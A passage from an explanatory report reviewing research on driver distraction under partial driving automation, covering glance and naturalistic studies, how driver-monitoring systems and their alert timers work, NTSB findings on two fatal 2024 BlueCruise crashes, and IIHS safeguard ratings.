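| C | 3–4 | 7.9 | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Drivers in Groups A and B were at first more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the end they were less careful. Reagan and colleagues interpret this as growing trust, and they may be right, but these two groups hardly used the system. Group B's figure for the last two weeks represents about nine minutes of eating, grooming and similar tasks among ten people, and one person eating a long meal could account for most of it.

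Over the whole month, weighted by hours, groups A and B each spent about 11% of their Pilot Assist time on other tasks, compared with 14% and 12% when driving by hand. These two groups therefore did other tasks more often with the system on only in the second half of the month, although IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups did so.

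Group C's result is the more important one. The group did more than four fifths of all the Pilot Assist driving in the trial, and from the start its drivers spent about a third of that time on other tasks, roughly twice their rate when driving by hand. They had the newest software, but IIHS had also changed its recruitment and training. It recruited people who drove at least 100 highway miles a week, and it gave them training that emphasized the system's benefits, whereas the earlier training had emphasized its limits. The trial cannot show which of these changes mattered. Group C also had only nine drivers, and once Reagan and colleagues allowed for repeated observations of the same people, the difference from driving by hand was statistically clear in the first two weeks but not in the last two.

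The measure is also broad. Group C's drivers spent about a quarter of their Pilot Assist time on the phone or the car's controls, but less than 1% manipulating the phone. Across all of the group's driving, simply holding a phone made up well over half of this category, and a driver holding a phone may still be watching the road.

Pilot Assist requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but Group A took both hands off for 0.5% of its time using the system in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the last two. Group B almost never took both hands off, yet its time on other tasks tripled, so keeping one hand on the wheel does not stop a driver from eating or grooming with the other.

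The trial was published in a journal as Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. The systems it tested are older than that date suggests, because the cars were 2017 models and the last volunteer returned one in May 2019. The trial is also not independent of an often-quoted earlier result, which came from the same group A drivers. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that, after a month, these drivers were over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as when driving manually.

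Much larger recordings show the same pattern. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, combined four naturalistic datasets, which record people's ordinary driving over long periods. They compared times when a car's partial automation was on with times when it was available but off. With it on, drivers did other tasks significantly more often and spent a larger share of their time on them. Drivers new to partial automation also took longer over tasks on the center screen and instrument panel than experienced drivers.

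### Where drivers look

Glance studies directly measure whether drivers are watching the road. Video of their hands can't show this, since a person can eat and look ahead at the same time.

For *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention* (2019), Gaspar and Carney had ten people commute in a Tesla Model S for a week on a busy interstate, using Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable. The drivers looked at the road ahead 74% of the time and at the instrument panel 13% of the time. With Autopilot on, their longest single glances away from the road were longer, and so was the total time they looked away during a cluster of quick glances.

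Those long looks matter more than the average. A driver who looks away for 6 seconds of every minute could do so in twelve half-second glances or one 6-second look. Either way, the driver watches the road 90% of the time, but at 70 mph the car travels more than 600 feet during the 6-second look.

Morando and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, measured drivers' glances around 290 non-emergency Autopilot disengagements on highways. Drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time with Autopilot on than when driving manually. They made fewer driving-related glances off the road and more glances toward their lap or the center screen. Of these lap and center-screen glances, 22% lasted over 2 seconds. *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds* reports that two earlier studies of other cars with similar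 features found 8% to 11%. Drivers did not compensate by looking at the road for longer between glances away.

Suppose a stopped car comes into view 5 seconds ahead, just as the driver looks down for 2 seconds. When the driver looks up, 3 seconds remain, but even an attentive driver needs 3.8 seconds to stop from 70 mph. The driver can only steer around the car or brake to make the crash less severe.

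*Visual attention and steering wheel control*, another 2021 paper by Morando's team, covers 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic. Immediately after they switched Autopilot on, the share of glances toward their lap and the center screen rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. This timing fits complacency better than a vigilance decrement like the one Mackworth found, which would take many minutes to appear. The owners seem to have learned what the car could do and moved their attention elsewhere.

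Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues (2018), in *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems*, filmed 16 Tesla owners for three days and found that they kept their eyes on the road 89% of the time with Autopilot on. Their looks away resembled those of people tuning a radio while driving by hand, but varied much more. The owners either mostly kept their hands on the wheel or mostly didn't, and both groups looked away about equally. These findings sound more reassuring than Morando's partly because they compare Autopilot use with tuning a radio, which already takes a driver's eyes off the road.

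Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) studied 14 drivers in real traffic at moments when hands-free automation switched itself off. The drivers looked at the road for shorter stretches and glanced back and forth between it and the instrument panel, probably to find out what the car was doing. Part of their attention therefore went to the dashboard just when they had to steer again.

### The MIT study of Autopilot drivers

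The best-known evidence that drivers stay attentive comes from *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT. They recorded Tesla drivers during everyday driving and examined 18,928 occasions when Autopilot was switched off. In about 8,700 of these, the car had been in what they called a tricky situation, and they judged how well the driver had handled it.

Slashdot's summary, *MIT Study*, reports that the drivers covered 323,384 miles, about 35% of them with Autopilot. In 90.6% of the tricky situations the driver acted before trouble developed, and in 4.5% the driver reacted quickly afterward. The researchers put 4.9% in another category and found no slow responses or missed hazards. They concluded that these drivers maintained "functional vigilance", meaning that they noticed and dealt with problems in practice, wherever they were looking.

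Elon Musk promoted the MIT study's result. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* argued that the study fell well short of showing that worries about Autopilot were unfounded and neglected the human factors central to the problem.

The team chose its cases from moments when Autopilot was switched off, and in most of those the driver had already noticed something, so the study was bound to find few failures to intervene. If a driver was reading a message while the car drifted toward the next lane and then corrected itself, for example, Autopilot stayed on and the event never entered the sample.

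The tricky situations were also common. The drivers covered about 112,500 miles on Autopilot and met an average of one every 13 miles, so they had frequent practice at handling them. The mistakes that matter most for safety are much rarer. The break-even example in the previous section had one mistake every 140,000 miles, which is further than all the Autopilot driving in this study. People driving by hand would have had about 0.2 reported crashes over 112,500 miles, so the absence of crashes doesn't tell us much either.

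The study does show that drivers in those early Teslas readily took over to handle the car's everyday limitations, which is evidence against the cruder claim that everyone who uses Autopilot stops supervising altogether.

### Reaction times and brain waves in Utah

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a nonprofit that American motor clubs support, funded the most elaborate of these studies at the University of Utah. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) recruited 30 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove one of five models (two Teslas, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan, from 2017 or 2018) on two interstates near Salt Lake City: I-15, which is straight and busy, and I-80, which winds through mountains. They drove each road by hand and with the automation on, then commuted in the car for six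 to eight weeks and repeated the test.

During the test drives, a device on the driver's forearm buzzed every 3 to 5 seconds, and the driver pressed a button each time. A slower response is meant to indicate that driving is keeping the person's mind busier. On average, people took 354 milliseconds to respond in a parked car and 450 milliseconds while driving.

| Road | First session, by hand | First session, automation on | After 6–8 weeks, by hand | After 6–8 weeks, automation on |
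|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-15, straight | 431 ms | 476 ms | 419 ms | 439 ms |
| I-80, winding | 435 ms | 483 ms | 434 ms | 479 ms |

Drivers responded more slowly with the automation on. Strayer and colleagues infer that supervising the car took more mental effort than driving it, so if anything people were paying more attention to the road. After weeks of practice, the delay had shrunk from 45 to 20 milliseconds on the straight road but had hardly changed on the winding one. *This is your brain on autopilot 2.0* (McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues, 2024) reports the same experiment on the same 30 drivers, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

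A slow response can also mean the opposite, that the driver is drifting off, and other researchers have used almost the same kind of task to measure alertness. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies, cites work by Biondi and colleagues that attributes drivers' slower responses under partial automation to too little mental work, not too much. Researchers can't tell from reaction time alone which explanation is correct.

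The Utah team also recorded drivers' brain waves. Frontal theta power rises with mental effort, and parietal alpha power rises when people stop attending to what they see. Neither differed significantly between driving by hand and supervising the automation, before or after the weeks of practice.

The alpha result is weaker evidence than it looks. Alpha power was about four times as high when people closed their eyes as when they drove (7.09 against 1.74), so the equipment worked. But it did not differ significantly between driving on the interstate and sitting in a parked car with eyes open, answering the buzzer (1.74 against 2.00). If the measure can't distinguish those two conditions, it probably can't detect a driver who is paying somewhat less attention than usual. Theta power did differ between them, so its result is more informative.

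The test drives also differed from ordinary commuting because a researcher sat in the car and drivers had to respond to the buzzer about 15 times a minute. Mackworth found that a telephone call restored his observers' performance, and the frequent buzzer might help drivers in the same way.

In the more realistic part of the study, cameras recorded drivers over weeks of commuting. They had the automation on more than 70% of the time and had to drive by hand on some days for comparison. The car's warnings became more frequent as drivers gained experience, which Strayer and colleagues take as a sign of more relaxed monitoring. Drivers also did other tasks more often as the weeks went on, but the increase was about the same whether they drove by hand or with the automation on. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) suggests in its summary that people were simply getting comfortable with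 multitasking in these particular cars. Fatigue and fidgeting did not differ between manual and automated driving.

The drivers' own accounts were less reassuring than the video. In surveys during the same weeks, they reported doing more things unrelated to driving with the automation on, and letting their minds wander more as they got used to it. They also said that they understood the risks and chose when to use the system. Video can't show whether a driver's mind is wandering, so both sets of results may be accurate.

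### Why the studies disagree

The British review is the best available summary of the evidence, which is mixed. The Department for Transport commissioned it from the National Centre for Social Research, which selected 59 academic studies from more than 6,000 search results. Thirty took place in real vehicles, 21 in simulators, and 8 were surveys. Only five were naturalistic studies of everyday driving.

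In most of the evidence the review covers, people using partial automation looked away more, checked their mirrors less and anticipated fewer hazards than in manual driving. The findings on workload were mixed. Three studies found that automation raised it, four found that it lowered it, and seven found little or no difference. One Dutch road experiment falls into two of these groups because drivers felt that supervising was no harder than driving, while their reaction times suggested that it was.

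Part of the conflict between the Utah results and Morando's comes from comparing different measures. Workload measures show how much effort a driver is making at a given moment, while glance measures show where the driver is looking. A driver can find supervision tiring and still look at a phone for 3 seconds at a time, so both sets of results could be true of the same person.

Experience with the system explains some of the remaining differences between studies. According to the review, the road studies that found drivers as engaged with automation as without it all used people who were new to it. A car that steers itself is interesting for the first hour, and few people would trust it enough to ignore it. Morando's team, by contrast, filmed owners. But experience doesn't explain everything, because IIHS's group C was distracted in its first two weeks, and the Utah drivers were still fairly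 attentive after six weeks.

| Study | Who drove, and for how long | Who decided when the automation was on | What the researchers measured | Attention with the automation on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan and colleagues | 29 volunteers, four weeks | The driver | Tasks and hands, from video | Lower, late in the month or from the start |
| Gaspar and Carney | 10 volunteers, one week | The driver | Glances | Longer looks away |
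| Morando and colleagues | Tesla drivers, 290 occasions | The driver | Glances | Longer looks away, more of them downward |
| Shutko and colleagues | 16 Tesla owners, three days | The driver | Glances and hands | Similar to tuning a radio by hand |
| *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* | Tesla drivers, 323,384 miles in all | The driver | Responses when Autopilot was switched off | No missed hazards |
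| Strayer and colleagues, test drives | 30 newcomers, before and after 6–8 weeks | The researchers | Reaction time and brain waves | Same or higher |
| Strayer and colleagues, commuting | The same 30 people | The driver, except on manual days | Tasks, from video | Similar to driving by hand |
| Klauer and colleagues | Four sets of drivers, some experienced | The driver | Tasks, from recordings | Lower |

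The third column shows a problem with most of the studies. People switch automation on when the road is easy, and on easy roads they would probably do more other things anyway. Some may switch it on because they want to answer a message. In either case, drivers would be more distracted with automation on even if automation didn't cause the distraction. The Utah commuting study dealt with this better than the others by making people drive by hand on some days, and it is also the one that found no extra distraction. But its 30 drivers are too few to rule out a modest effect.

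Drivers' behavior also depends on the road and the time of day. Morando, in *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, found that glances depended closely on whether the driver was following another car and on the light, as well as on automation. In Utah, practice reduced drivers' effort only on the straight interstate. A Swedish motorway experiment in the British review found that partial automation made drivers sleepier mainly at night, when they were already tired. Studies that average over roads and hours can therefore miss a problem concentrated on dull night drives. Both of the BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB investigated happened at night.

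Requiring hands on the wheel seems to affect where drivers look less than one might expect. In Shutko's study, owners of hands-on and hands-free systems looked away equally often, and the Volvo drivers on the test track crashed about as often with hands on as off. But in a French simulator study that the review covers, drivers felt like passengers when they could let go of the wheel and responsible when they had to hold it. They also reacted later and strayed further out of their lane with their hands off.

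All these drivers knew they were being filmed. That probably made them behave better both with and without automation, so the absolute figures are likely to be optimistic. How it affects the comparison between the two is harder to guess. Filming doesn't restrain everyone, since Google's volunteers napped on camera.

### City streets

Almost all of this evidence comes from highways. FSD also drives in cities, and Tesla says it covered nearly 2 billion miles in 2025 across all types of road. Independent researchers do not appear to have published a study of where drivers look when they use it in cities.

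*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes interviews with 17 people who had used FSD for at least six months, about their habits, how much they relied on the system and how they managed the risks. Interviews can show what owners believe they do, but not how long they look at the screen while the car waits to turn left. Seventeen people from an enthusiastic owner community are also unlikely to be typical.

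The highway findings suggest two opposite guesses about city driving. Drivers on Utah's winding road were still working hard after weeks of practice, so streets full of cyclists and traffic lights may hold a supervisor's attention better than an empty interstate. But group C's drivers, whose system worked well on the roads they used most, were the most distracted of all. A car that handles nearly every intersection correctly could produce the same habits in the city, where hazards develop faster. The first guess is probably better for a system that still makes frequent visible mistakes, and the second for one that rarely makes them.

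Newer cars also monitor their drivers more closely. The 2017 Volvos and the Autopilot in another IIHS trial sensed only whether someone was turning the wheel. The 14 drivers in the Autopilot trial learned within a month to time their responses to the system's reminders. Current Teslas use a cabin camera, which may have changed how often people look away. The Department for Transport's reviewers warn policymakers against relying too heavily on the older research when regulating systems that start maneuvers themselves.

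Better data may be on the way. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a project that uses recordings of more than 230 drivers, each followed for up to 18 months, in cars with partial automation. Researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute also plan to examine whether drivers switch the automation on because they are about to do something else or are getting sleepy, which no earlier study in this group could determine.

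### What the studies agree on, and what they don't

Drivers who regularly used partial automation on highways, in cars from roughly 2016 to 2020, tended to do more unrelated tasks while it was on and to look away from the road for longer at a time. Teams with different cars, methods and sponsors found this, so small samples are unlikely to explain all of it. IIHS still held this view in 2026, when Jessica Jermakian, who leads its vehicle research, said that people are more likely to be distracted when using adaptive cruise control and lane centering, according to Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*.

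The same evidence shows that most drivers keep supervising. Tesla owners kept their eyes on the road for most of the drive, and drivers regularly took over when the car met an everyday difficulty. A driver who watches the road most of the time will catch most of the frequent, visible mistakes but can still miss a rare one that happens during a 3-second look at the screen.

Drivers are more distracted when the car steers, but researchers disagree about how much of the increase automation causes. If drivers only wait until the car is steering to send messages they would have sent anyway, total distraction stays the same and some of it may become safer. Reagan and colleagues accept that, other things being equal, a driver eating lunch should be safer if the car is keeping its lane and distance, but point out that nobody has demonstrated this. If automation leads drivers to do things they would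 never do while steering, the extra glances away from the road are a new risk.

These studies suggest that *m*, the share of the car's mistakes that drivers miss, rises as people get used to a system. They don't show by how much, because a long look away does harm only if the car makes a mistake during it, and none of the research teams measured how often their cars would have crashed if the driver hadn't stepped in.

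## How driver monitoring works and what it misses

Carmakers guard against distracted drivers mainly with driver monitoring systems, which use sensors and software to estimate whether drivers are paying attention and alert them if they seem distracted. These systems have improved since the cars in most of the road studies were built. But in the last five seconds before each of two fatal crashes in 2024, a Ford's monitoring system rated the driver as attentive, and the driver neither braked nor steered.

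### What the sensors measure

Many cars check for a hand on the wheel by measuring torque, the turning force on the steering. In a 2020 Tesla Model 3, the driver has to move the wheel for the sensor to register anything, according to Mueller, Gershon and colleagues in *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), so a hand that merely rests on the rim goes undetected. Yet a driver can look at a phone most of the time and still register by nudging the wheel now and then. In the 2016 crash that killed an Autopilot user in Williston, Florida, the car had detected torque for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, according to the NTSB. Some cars use sensors that respond to touch instead of force. These detect a resting hand but can't detect where the driver is looking.

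A camera gives better evidence. Ford mounts one on top of the steering column, facing the driver, and software uses the position of the head and eyes to estimate where the driver is looking. It assigns the estimate to a zone, such as the windshield, instrument panel, center screen, side windows or footwells, and only looking at the windshield counts as attentive. The estimate can be off by up to 4.1 degrees, which is about 2.6 inches at the bottom edge of the windshield.

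Neither sensor measures what a driver is thinking. A camera would have classified the drivers on Volvo's test track as attentive, including those who hit the object in front of them because they expected the car to avoid it.

Ford's monitor also cannot recognize a drowsy or drunk driver. Ford has a separate drowsiness feature, but it relies on variations in the driver's steering, so it is useless while BlueCruise is steering.

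### From a glance to an alert

In the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, the NTSB found, BlueCruise's monitor follows roughly these steps:

1. The software classifies the driver's gaze as on or off the road ahead.
2. While the gaze is off the road, a timer runs.
3. If the gaze returns to the road for at least 0.2 seconds, the timer goes back to zero.
4. If the timer reaches 5 seconds, the car shows a warning on the instrument panel and sounds a chime. If the driver is already looking at the panel, the chime comes 3 seconds later.
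5. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration.
6. If that fails too, the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if the lane lines aren't visible.

Carmakers usually start with a mild alert because a loud one might annoy drivers or startle them into swerving. Some systems end with a lockout, which disables the feature for a time. After a lockout, drivers of the 2020 Model 3 had to steer by hand for the rest of the trip.

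The most important choices in this design are how long the timer runs and what resets it. Euro NCAP, a European program that rates new cars for safety, is stricter than Ford on both. According to Auto Express, a car needs a monitor that tracks the driver's eyes to earn Euro NCAP's top rating, and driver monitoring is worth 25 points from 2026, up from 2. The latest version of Euro NCAP's rules is the *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), from July 2026, but the figures below come from the October 2025 version, which the NTSB compared with Ford's design.

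| | Ford, 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP, for a top rating |
|---|---|---|
| One continuous look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No limit | Alert after 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds |
| Look at the road that clears the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated short looks |
| Distance covered at 70 mph before the alert for one long look | 513 feet | 308 feet |

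In theory, Ford's rule would allow a driver to look away from the road 96% of the time. Euro NCAP's rule is much stricter, but a 2-second look at the road can reset the count after nearly 10 seconds of looking elsewhere, so in the extreme case a driver could still look away about 80% of the time.

A stricter rule also produces more alerts, and drivers may tire of them. Seeing Machines' *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026) reports how often drivers would exceed Euro NCAP's limits in ordinary driving. Drivers looked away for 3 seconds or more about once every 1.1 hours, and exceeded the limit on repeated short looks about once every 4.8 hours. Roughly one alert an hour seems a small burden, though Seeing Machines sells monitoring technology and so has an interest in showing that the rules are workable. Drivers would also hear more alerts than this when the car steers, because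 they look away more, but those extra alerts would come from the behavior that monitoring is meant to catch.

Passing Euro NCAP's tests doesn't prove that a monitor can handle everything real drivers do. In Euro NCAP's (2025) test procedure, a driver acts out set movements. In one, the driver leans down toward the passenger footwell and keeps looking there until the warning comes, for up to 5 seconds.

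### The San Antonio driver's last seconds

The monitor in the Mach-E that hit a stopped Honda in San Antonio recorded where the driver was looking during the last 5 seconds before the crash. According to one passage in the NTSB's report, the driver looked at the road for a total of no more than 0.4 seconds. However, the individual glances listed in the report add up to 1 second, and the longest is 0.4 seconds.

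| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Ford's timer at the end of the look | Time away in these 5 seconds, as Euro NCAP would add it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Center screen | 1.4 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0 | 1.4 seconds |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Center screen | 1.6 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0 | 3.0 seconds |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Center screen | 1.0 second | 4.0 seconds |
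| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0 | 4.0 seconds |

Ford's timer never got past 1.6 seconds, so the car issued no alert. Its software rated the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Each look at the screen was also within the 2 seconds that NHTSA recommends as the longest single glance for in-car devices, but together the looks left the driver almost no time to see that the Honda wasn't moving.

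Euro NCAP's 3-second limit would not have triggered an alert in those 5 seconds either, but it would have triggered the two earlier alerts at least 2 seconds sooner. Ford's remote data show that BlueCruise gave those alerts 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after the driver had looked away continuously for at least 5 seconds. The later alert would have sounded when the Honda was about 1,100 feet ahead instead of 880, though it was in view at both distances.

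It is harder to say what the 10-second limit on repeated looks would have done. The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, based on adding the 4 seconds in the table to the two looks of 5 to 8 seconds each that set off the alerts. But most of the look that led to the alert at 29 seconds happened before the last 30 seconds began, so the sum covers the last 34 to 37 seconds. The data confirm that the driver looked away for at least 10 to 13 of the last 30 seconds.

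That is enough to reach Euro NCAP's limit, but only if the driver never looked at the road for 2 full seconds in between, which would have cleared the count. There are three possibilities:

- The driver looked at the road for 2 seconds after the second alert. The count would then have stood at 4 seconds or so at impact, with no further alert.
- The driver did so between the two alerts but not after the second. The count would have reached 10 only in the last moments. If the look before the second alert lasted 8 seconds, the new alert would have come no later than 2.6 seconds before impact. That leaves about a second of hard braking after a normal response time. If it lasted 5 seconds, there might have been no new alert at all.
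- The driver did not look at the road for 2 seconds at any point after the first alert. The 10-second alert would then have come no later than Ford's second alert did.

Nobody can tell which of these happened, because the car's recorder kept only 5 seconds of data and the remote data don't show each glance. The remote data also don't distinguish an alert after 5 seconds from one after 8.

No one can know whether an earlier alert would have saved the Honda's driver. BlueCruise gave the Ford's driver two alerts to look up in 21 seconds. The driver must have looked up both times, because otherwise the warnings would have escalated, but soon went back to the screen. Ford's logic doesn't keep track of recent alerts, so it treated the second as the start of a new sequence and played the same chime as the first. A monitor that counted recent alerts could have responded more forcefully the second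 time.

The camera also took one photograph, 2 seconds before impact, in which the driver's left eye appears closed and the right eye partly open. He could have been blinking, looking down at the screen or drowsy. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, and the driver told Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road". Investigators could not obtain the records of his second phone.

### The Philadelphia crash

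Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, another Mach-E was heading north on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72 mph and killed the drivers of both stopped cars, one standing in the road and the other getting out of a car.

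The NTSB found several causes. The Ford's driver was probably well over Pennsylvania's legal alcohol standard of 0.08 g/dL. From a hospital test three and a half hours after the crash, investigators estimated that the driver's blood alcohol level had been 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL when it happened. A blood test also found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis. BlueCruise allowed the driver to go about 27 mph over the 45 mph limit in a work zone. At that speed the Elantra was in view for about 5 seconds at most, compared with nearly 8 if the Ford had been going 45 mph. Another car swerved around the stopped vehicles just ahead of the Ford and may have hidden them for part of that time.

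Throughout the last 5 seconds before impact, the Ford's monitor classified the driver's gaze as on the windshield and rated the driver attentive with high confidence. But the photograph taken 2 seconds before impact shows a hand holding a dark object that looks like a phone in front of the driver's face.

In November 2024, investigators tested whether the camera system could have mistaken looking at a phone for looking at the road. At a Ford facility in Michigan, they put a man of similar height in the same position in another Mach-E and asked him to look at a series of markers and then at a phone. When he looked at a marker just below the windshield, the software almost always correctly registered his gaze as off the road. Whenever he looked at the phone, it registered his gaze as on the windshield.

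The tracking was therefore fairly accurate, but Ford's software misinterpreted the data. In this design, the camera can estimate the direction of the driver's gaze but not what the driver is looking at, so looking at a phone in line with the road counts as looking at the road. The camera's field of view also didn't include the space between the top of the steering wheel and the windshield, so the software had no other way to detect the phone. Euro NCAP requires monitors to detect a phone in that area.

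The NTSB concluded that this limitation "would have permitted" the driver to use a phone without an alert. Investigators think phone use was likely, but the NTSB did not say that it happened. Phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators never got access to the phone, which might have shown other activity.

A better monitor might not have prevented this crash, because the driver was drunk and the car was going so fast that even a sober driver would have had little time to react. But BlueCruise sounded an alert 26 seconds before impact, and within 3 seconds the software recorded the driver's eyes as back on the road. So even this driver responded when prompted. The system's rules did not require another alert in the last 23 seconds.

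The NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars count repeated short looks away and distinguish a look at the road from a look at something between the driver and the road. It also wants alerts timed to minimize how long drivers look away. It considers Ford's combination of a camera and a torque sensor an improvement on systems that rely on torque alone.

### How drivers adapt to reminders

Drivers learn a monitor's rules, often quickly. Mueller and colleagues, from IIHS and MIT, lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each had 90 minutes of training and drove the car for a month. At that time Autopilot monitored drivers only through the steering wheel, although the car had a cabin camera.

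Its reminders came in four stages. The first was a silent message and a flashing blue light on the center touchscreen, the car's only display. If the driver did not turn the wheel slightly, usually within about 15 seconds, the car sounded one tone, then two. Finally, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down, and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

In 12,161 miles on Autopilot, the drivers received 3,858 reminders, or one every 3.2 miles. All but 72 ended at the silent stage.

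| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the silent stage, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Average time to put a hand on the wheel after a reminder began | 2.8 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Total time with a reminder showing, all drivers | 62 minutes | 60 minutes |

The drivers learned to avoid the unpleasant later stages without paying more attention. In the analyzed clips, which cover the seconds before, during and after silent reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the last, and the share spent on unrelated tasks rose by 9 points. By the fourth week, drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner once a reminder ended. Reminders became more frequent but shorter, so the total time with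 a reminder showing barely changed (last row, calculated by multiplying the number of reminders by their average length).

Silent reminders increased overall, but reminders to drivers with both hands off the wheel increased much more, from roughly 50 per 1,000 miles in the first week to 190 in the fourth. In the first week, drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of reminders, because the sensor cannot detect a hand that isn't turning the wheel. By the fourth week, this was true of only 43%. The early false alarms may have contributed to the increase, because a driver who gets a reminder while holding the wheel learns to nudge it rather than to pay attention.

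The reminders even drew drivers' eyes off the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before a silent reminder but only 56% of the time while it was showing, because many looked at the touchscreen. A system that infers attention from drivers' hands and shows reminders on a screen can therefore make drivers look away from the road to respond.

Mueller and colleagues are more positive about the later stages, with some reason, since lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last. But one driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the decline mostly reflects how that driver learned. Three of the four drivers who experienced a lockout tried to turn Autopilot back on within minutes, which suggests that slowing the car would not have been enough. The study also had no comparison group without reminders, so it can't show how much worse the drivers might have behaved with no monitoring.

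Trading a few long lapses for many short ones probably makes driving somewhat safer, because a driver who looks up after 3 seconds may still have time to brake, while one who looks away for 20 seconds will not. But the improvement is smaller than the drop in escalated alerts suggests, since a car can reach a stopped vehicle within a 3-second lapse. The researchers suggest starting reminders earlier, escalating them faster, and taking into account how often a driver has needed them, none of which BlueCruise's timer did in San Antonio.

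### How the systems score

When IIHS announced its public ratings program for these safeguards, Automotive Fleet reported that a system would need to ensure that the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are on the wheel or ready to grab it to earn the top rating of "good". It would also need escalating alerts and an emergency procedure for a driver who doesn't respond. IIHS tests how well the car tracks the driver's eyes and head, and whether it detects a driver holding a phone-shaped object.

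IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports ratings for 14 systems. Eleven were rated "poor", the lowest rating, and two "marginal". The Teammate system on the Lexus LS was rated "acceptable", and none was rated "good". Autobody News reported that the Mustang Mach-E and the Tesla Model 3 were among those rated poor, though the ratings apply only to the models that IIHS tested.

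The NTSB says that IIHS and Consumer Reports both rated BlueCruise favorably compared with other companies' systems. That is hard to reconcile with IIHS's "poor" rating, unless the NTSB means that BlueCruise did better than other weak systems. The NTSB also notes that the two organizations disagreed about some of the same vehicles, which is unsurprising because there is no agreed standard for what a monitor should do.

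These ratings date from March 2024, and carmakers can change a monitor with a software update. The ratings also measure how the safeguards are designed, not how many crashes they prevent. A car could score well and still have a driver who looks at the road without noticing anything on it.

### Tesla and texting

According to Digital Trends, Tesla has moved from torque sensing to a cabin camera, which has been its main way of monitoring drivers since 2024. Camera-based monitoring doesn't activate in poor light or when something hides the driver's eyes, according to the owner's manual.

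In late 2025 Tesla also signaled that it would relax its rules on phones. At the company's annual meeting in November, Musk said the car was "a little strict about keeping eyes on the road" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*). He expected Tesla to allow drivers to text within a month or two, after a close look at the safety statistics. On December 4 an owner asked whether the latest version of FSD permitted it, and Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes."

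Musk did not specify how long a driver could look down or in what traffic. Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state, and the manual for Tesla's Model Y told owners not to use handheld devices with Autopilot features. Tesla did not respond to Rogelberg's request for comment.

There is a reasonable case for a monitor that adjusts to traffic. Looking away for 3 seconds is much less dangerous on an empty road than in dense traffic, but a fixed timer treats both the same. A monitor that allowed longer glances away on quiet roads might annoy drivers less and make them more likely to cooperate when attention matters most. It also fits the argument that people should check a system less often as it becomes more reliable.

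The weakness is that the car uses the same sensors to assess traffic as it does to drive. If it fails to detect a stopped vehicle, its software treats the road as clear, and a monitor that relaxes on clear roads would relax just when the driver needs to be watching. In San Antonio, where traffic was sparse and the Ford never detected the Honda, such a monitor would probably have been at its most lenient.

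Alexandra Mueller, the IIHS scientist who led the study of Autopilot reminders, raised another problem with Musk's reliance on safety statistics. If a company starts to allow texting, Mueller told Rogelberg, "all your safety assessments on the technology don't apply anymore", because the driver is doing a different job. Tesla measured its crash rate while drivers were supposed to keep their eyes on the road. If texting doubles *m*, the share of the car's mistakes that drivers miss, the crashes caused by those mistakes double too, unless the software has become twice as good. A low crash rate under strict monitoring is therefore weak evidence that lenient monitoring is safe. Tesla could find out by relaxing the rule for a random sample of cars and comparing their crashes with the rest, but it would be testing on other road users as well as its customers.

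### Sleeping drivers

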